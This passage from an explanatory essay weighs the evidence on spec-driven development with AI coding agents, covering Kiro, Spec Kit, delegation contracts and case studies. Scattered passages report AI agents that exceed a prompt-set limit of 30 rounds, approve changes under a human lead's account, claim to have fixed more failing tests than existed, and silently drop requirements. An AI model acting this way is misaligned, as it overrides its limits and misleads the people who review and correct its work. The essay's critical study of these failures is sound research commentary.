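THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the transfer and change no balance.
```

The table shows the stages in Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, together with an optional analysis step.

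| Stage | What Kiro produces | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | User stories and EARS rules | Adds missing cases and confirms the rules |
| Analysis (optional) | Questions with two possible answers | Chooses the intended meaning |
| Design | A technical design and a list of properties | Judges the architecture and technology |
| Tasks | A list of steps, some of them optional | Sets priorities |
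| Implementation | Code and test results | Decides what to change if a test fails |

A domain expert could do the first two jobs, which concern only what the software should do, but judging a design takes a programmer. Kiro also has a Quick Plan mode, which produces the requirements, design and tasks in one pass without stopping for approval.

The analysis step resembles the methods for judging a specification by examples. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model translates each requirement into logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If a few readings account for most of the translations, Kiro asks the user to choose between the two most common. For the phrase "remove the record", it asks whether the record should be deleted entirely or hidden from users and kept for audits. The user never sees the logic. Users can let a language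 model answer for them, but then they haven't confirmed which reading they meant.

The solver also checks for conflicting rules and for situations that no rule covers. In one example, one rule requires an order system to backorder items when stock runs out, while another forbids backorders. Kiro's engineers concede that the analysis needs background knowledge that people rarely write down. Without the fact that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it, for example, the solver may report problems that could never occur.

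It could also miss a self-transfer. The first rule above applies when Ana pays herself, so the solver would find no gap. It would also find no ambiguity if every translation made the same assumption.

In the design stage, Kiro identifies which requirements it can test and extracts properties from them. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* gives the example of a car sales app, where adding any car to any user's favourites must make it appear in that user's list. Hovering over a property in Kiro shows which requirement it came from. But a supervisor who can't read code can approve only the English, not the test and input generator that Kiro also writes. The generator may produce too narrow a range of inputs.

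The property-based tests are optional by default, and Kiro offers them only in its desktop editor. Someone who accepts the defaults may therefore approve clear requirements and never run the tests based on them. When a test fails, Kiro shows the failing case and can help the user change the code, the test or the requirement. Changing the test or the requirement is sometimes right, but it is also an easy way to get rid of a failure without fixing the code.

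### A bug that Kiro caught

The most detailed public example of this workflow is on Kiro's own website. Dakwala's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes a chat application that stored API keys, the passwords a program uses to access an AI company's models. Kiro chose the property that loading a key saved under any provider's name must return the same key.

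The test failed on its 75th run, with the provider name `__proto__`. JavaScript reserves that name for an internal link between objects, so the program failed to store the key and returned an empty object. Kiro then changed the storage code to treat `__proto__` like any other name. With a limit of ten runs instead of the default 100, the test would have stopped before reaching the failure.

A non-programmer could agree with this property and see that the key had not come back, but probably couldn't explain the failure or judge the repair. The test found the bug partly because the developers of fast-check, the testing library, had put `__proto__` on a list of strings that often cause trouble. Dakwala concedes that nobody could have exploited the bug in the program as it stood. This vendor's account of one success shows that the workflow can find a fault that reviewers might miss, but it gives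 no figures for false alarms or for projects in which the tests found nothing.

Independent evidence is scarce. *VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) had Kiro and two rival tools, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, write tests for 15 student projects. The tests often ran without trouble but had weak assertions and missed edge cases, according to the AI agents that graded them. The researchers asked for ordinary unit tests, however, so the results don't apply to Kiro's properties, which no independent study appears to have evaluated.

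### Spec Kit and rules in plain language

GitHub's Spec Kit also produces a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, but leaves them in natural language. An agent can write tests based on these documents, but no checker can compare the documents themselves with the code, so a person or another language model has to do that. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent may accept code because an ambiguous requirement allows it, even if the user meant something else.

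The risk depends on how much people rely on the specification. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) distinguishes three levels of reliance. People may use a specification for one task, keep it for later changes, or edit only the specification. At the third level, a reliable check is essential because nobody maintains the code by hand.

Early users reported that Spec Kit still left them with a lot of work. In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer who rebuilt part of a hobby app complained of long waits and "a sea of markdown documents". In OrangeLoops' *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026), a software company reports that it generated a working backend and a first version of a mobile app from a list of 195 tasks in about two hours, then spent four days on testing, debugging, review and other work to stabilise the result.

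Rules for the agent's own conduct have the same weakness when they exist only as prose. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied nine features of their own projects, which they developed with Claude Code. After each block of tasks, the agent in charge had to compare the project's files with an earlier list and stop if it found an undeclared change. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases. Most of the changes came from Abdo and Brom's own requests and the computer's environment, so they were not signs of misbehavior by the agent. But the agent both ran the check and decided how to respond. Abdo and Brom also cite a study in which an agent reached 67 rounds of work although its prompt limited it to 30, while agents kept to limits that a program enforced.

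### What happens to specifications at work

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven tools. The other 13 mostly read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Nearly all interviewees relied on agent-written tests, and only some also reviewed the code.

Public records also show little sign of careful human review, though people may have discussed the files elsewhere. In the 266 popular projects the researchers selected for sustained use of specifications, 98% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and automated accounts wrote over two thirds of the comments attached to particular lines.

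A recorded approval may not mean that a person approved the change. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to review each change. For 71 of the 263 changes accepted under this rule, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

Specifications also go out of date. If a specification requires sessions to expire after 30 minutes and the agent writes code that waits 60, the code is wrong, but if the owner later decides on 60 and nobody updates the document, the specification is wrong. A check can reveal the disagreement in both cases, but somebody has to decide whether to change the code or the specification. An outdated document can also mislead the next agent. In another study that Abdo and Brom cite, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed an outdated instruction file over the existing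 code in 90% of the choices they made without a corrective instruction.

Most practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team wrote on Reddit that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code". This is only one team's report, but Agarwal and colleagues found no stronger evidence that specifications do improve code.

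### Instructions and delegation contracts

People seem to specify more for an AI than for a colleague. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe a project lasting several months in two documents, one for an AI and one for a colleague. With 20 minutes for each, the participants wrote an average of 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. They gave the colleague a goal and room to explore, which the researchers compare to a compass, while they gave the AI "railway tracks", such as fixed output formats, lists of sources and points at which it had to stop and ask.

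One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" might pick one that was powerful but very hard to maintain, and expected a human to recognise the unstated need for something simple. All 16 participants were experienced AI users at one institution. Nobody gave the documents to an AI, so the study shows what people thought an AI needed but not what worked. The models they had in mind are also more than a year old.

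Much of this extra detail concerns how to do the work. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample of specifications and estimated that 78% of the files in the 266 projects contained such detail. Many named particular functions, files or software versions, which can change even when the intended behaviour does not. The contract for the transfer avoids this problem because it constrains the resulting balances and leaves the method to the agent.

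*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) uses "contract" in a different sense, to mean a written agreement about the agent's task, the files it may change, the evidence it must return and the criteria for accepting the work. A delegation contract has no formal preconditions or postconditions, and no verifier checks the code against it.

Schmalbach gave two Claude models ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. In each of 30 pairs of runs, one run used an ordinary request and the other used a delegation contract. Four more runs used a longer report template. All 64 runs passed hidden checks, and none changed a file it shouldn't have, so the contracts had no failures to prevent. Harder tasks might give a different result.

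The contracts did improve the agents' reports. Reviewers who didn't know whether an agent had received a contract rated the evidence 4.73 out of 5 with one and 3.90 without. However, the reviewers were language models from the same family as the agents, and an AI assistant ran the study and drafted the paper. The scores also rose partly because the contract asked for much of the evidence that earned a higher score. The reviewers were not significantly more willing to accept the work.

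A supervisor can still borrow one idea from the experiment and ask for the evidence they need. None of the agents given an ordinary request described the known limitations of their work, but 80% of those given a contract did. No agent listed the remaining risks until the longer template required it, and then all four did. Agents with contracts used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer. Their reports still need checking, since one agent claimed to have fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing.

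### A bank specified without reading the code

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026), an IBM researcher specified a simulated bank in English with some mathematical notation and had ChatGPT write the program. The first version, which handled only immediate transfers, was 106 lines of Python, and adding scheduled transfers brought the program to 265.

Farchi reviewed the specification and a proof that transfers never change the total of all balances, rather than reading the code line by line. He also had the program compare the total before and after each transfer. The same proof covered both versions, and the comparison passed in every run. This supports the claim that one invariant can save a supervisor from reading a growing amount of code. But the proof applied to the specification, not the Python, and an unchanged total is a weak requirement on its own.

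After the code was written, the AI rewrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. Farchi treats Z as an internal format that users need not read, but he found a serious omission when he reviewed the Z version himself. Each transfer named a user and an account, but nothing required the account to belong to that user, so the contract would have let Ana spend Ben's money. The proof could not reveal this because paying from the wrong account leaves the total unchanged.

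The corrected specification still allows self-transfers, for which the proof of the invariant no longer works. The AI also proposed a list of situations to test, which Farchi judged adequate, but it doesn't include self-transfers.

When specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without saying so. In a separate test, Farchi let the AI decide how to divide the system into interfaces, and it left out the initial state. A checker can't catch an omission like this. Numbering the requirements and asking where each one is covered would make omissions easier to notice, even for someone who can't read the notation.

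*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) reports a much larger change made without human code review. An agent altered 189 files in a program of about 718,000 lines, so that closing a panel would no longer stop the AI request running in it. It first compared its specification with the existing code in 14 rounds, then compared the new code with the specification in 17 more. These rounds corrected 201 defects before anyone ran the program. The work took three days and cost $2,430, and Abenhaïm observed no bugs in about 30 later sessions.

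The stopping rule was two rounds in a row with no findings. Rounds 10 to 14 of the code check found only three or four defects each, but round 15 found ten, so a low count did not mean the work was nearly finished. The same model wrote and checked the code, and could have missed the same fault in every round. The specification was 55 pages long, and under the protocol the operator only skims the first draft.

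Case reports like these can show that something is possible and expose kinds of failure that others should look for, such as the missing rule about ownership. They can't show how often the method succeeds, or whether the same agent would have done as well without it. Farchi both wrote the specification and judged the result, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent he used. Both acknowledge these limits. Abenhaïm published the session logs but not the code, so outsiders can inspect the process but can't repeat it on the same program.

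### People who do not program

There is very little field evidence about non-programmers. All 21 practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues had at least a year of software development experience. Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents*, studied third-year undergraduates in a software development course. The students produced more with agents but tended to carry on without fully understanding the code. They were at least learning to program, and their instructors could check their understanding.

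The most encouraging evidence is second-hand. One interviewee quoted a product owner, who decides what a development team should build, as saying "Now I see what my developers are doing". A few other teams found that specifications helped developers and their colleagues understand each other. But following the work is easier than noticing that a requirement is wrong or missing. Kiro recommends EARS as clear to "both technical and non-technical stakeholders", but no published study appears to have tested whether non-technical readers can find mistakes in requirements written in it.
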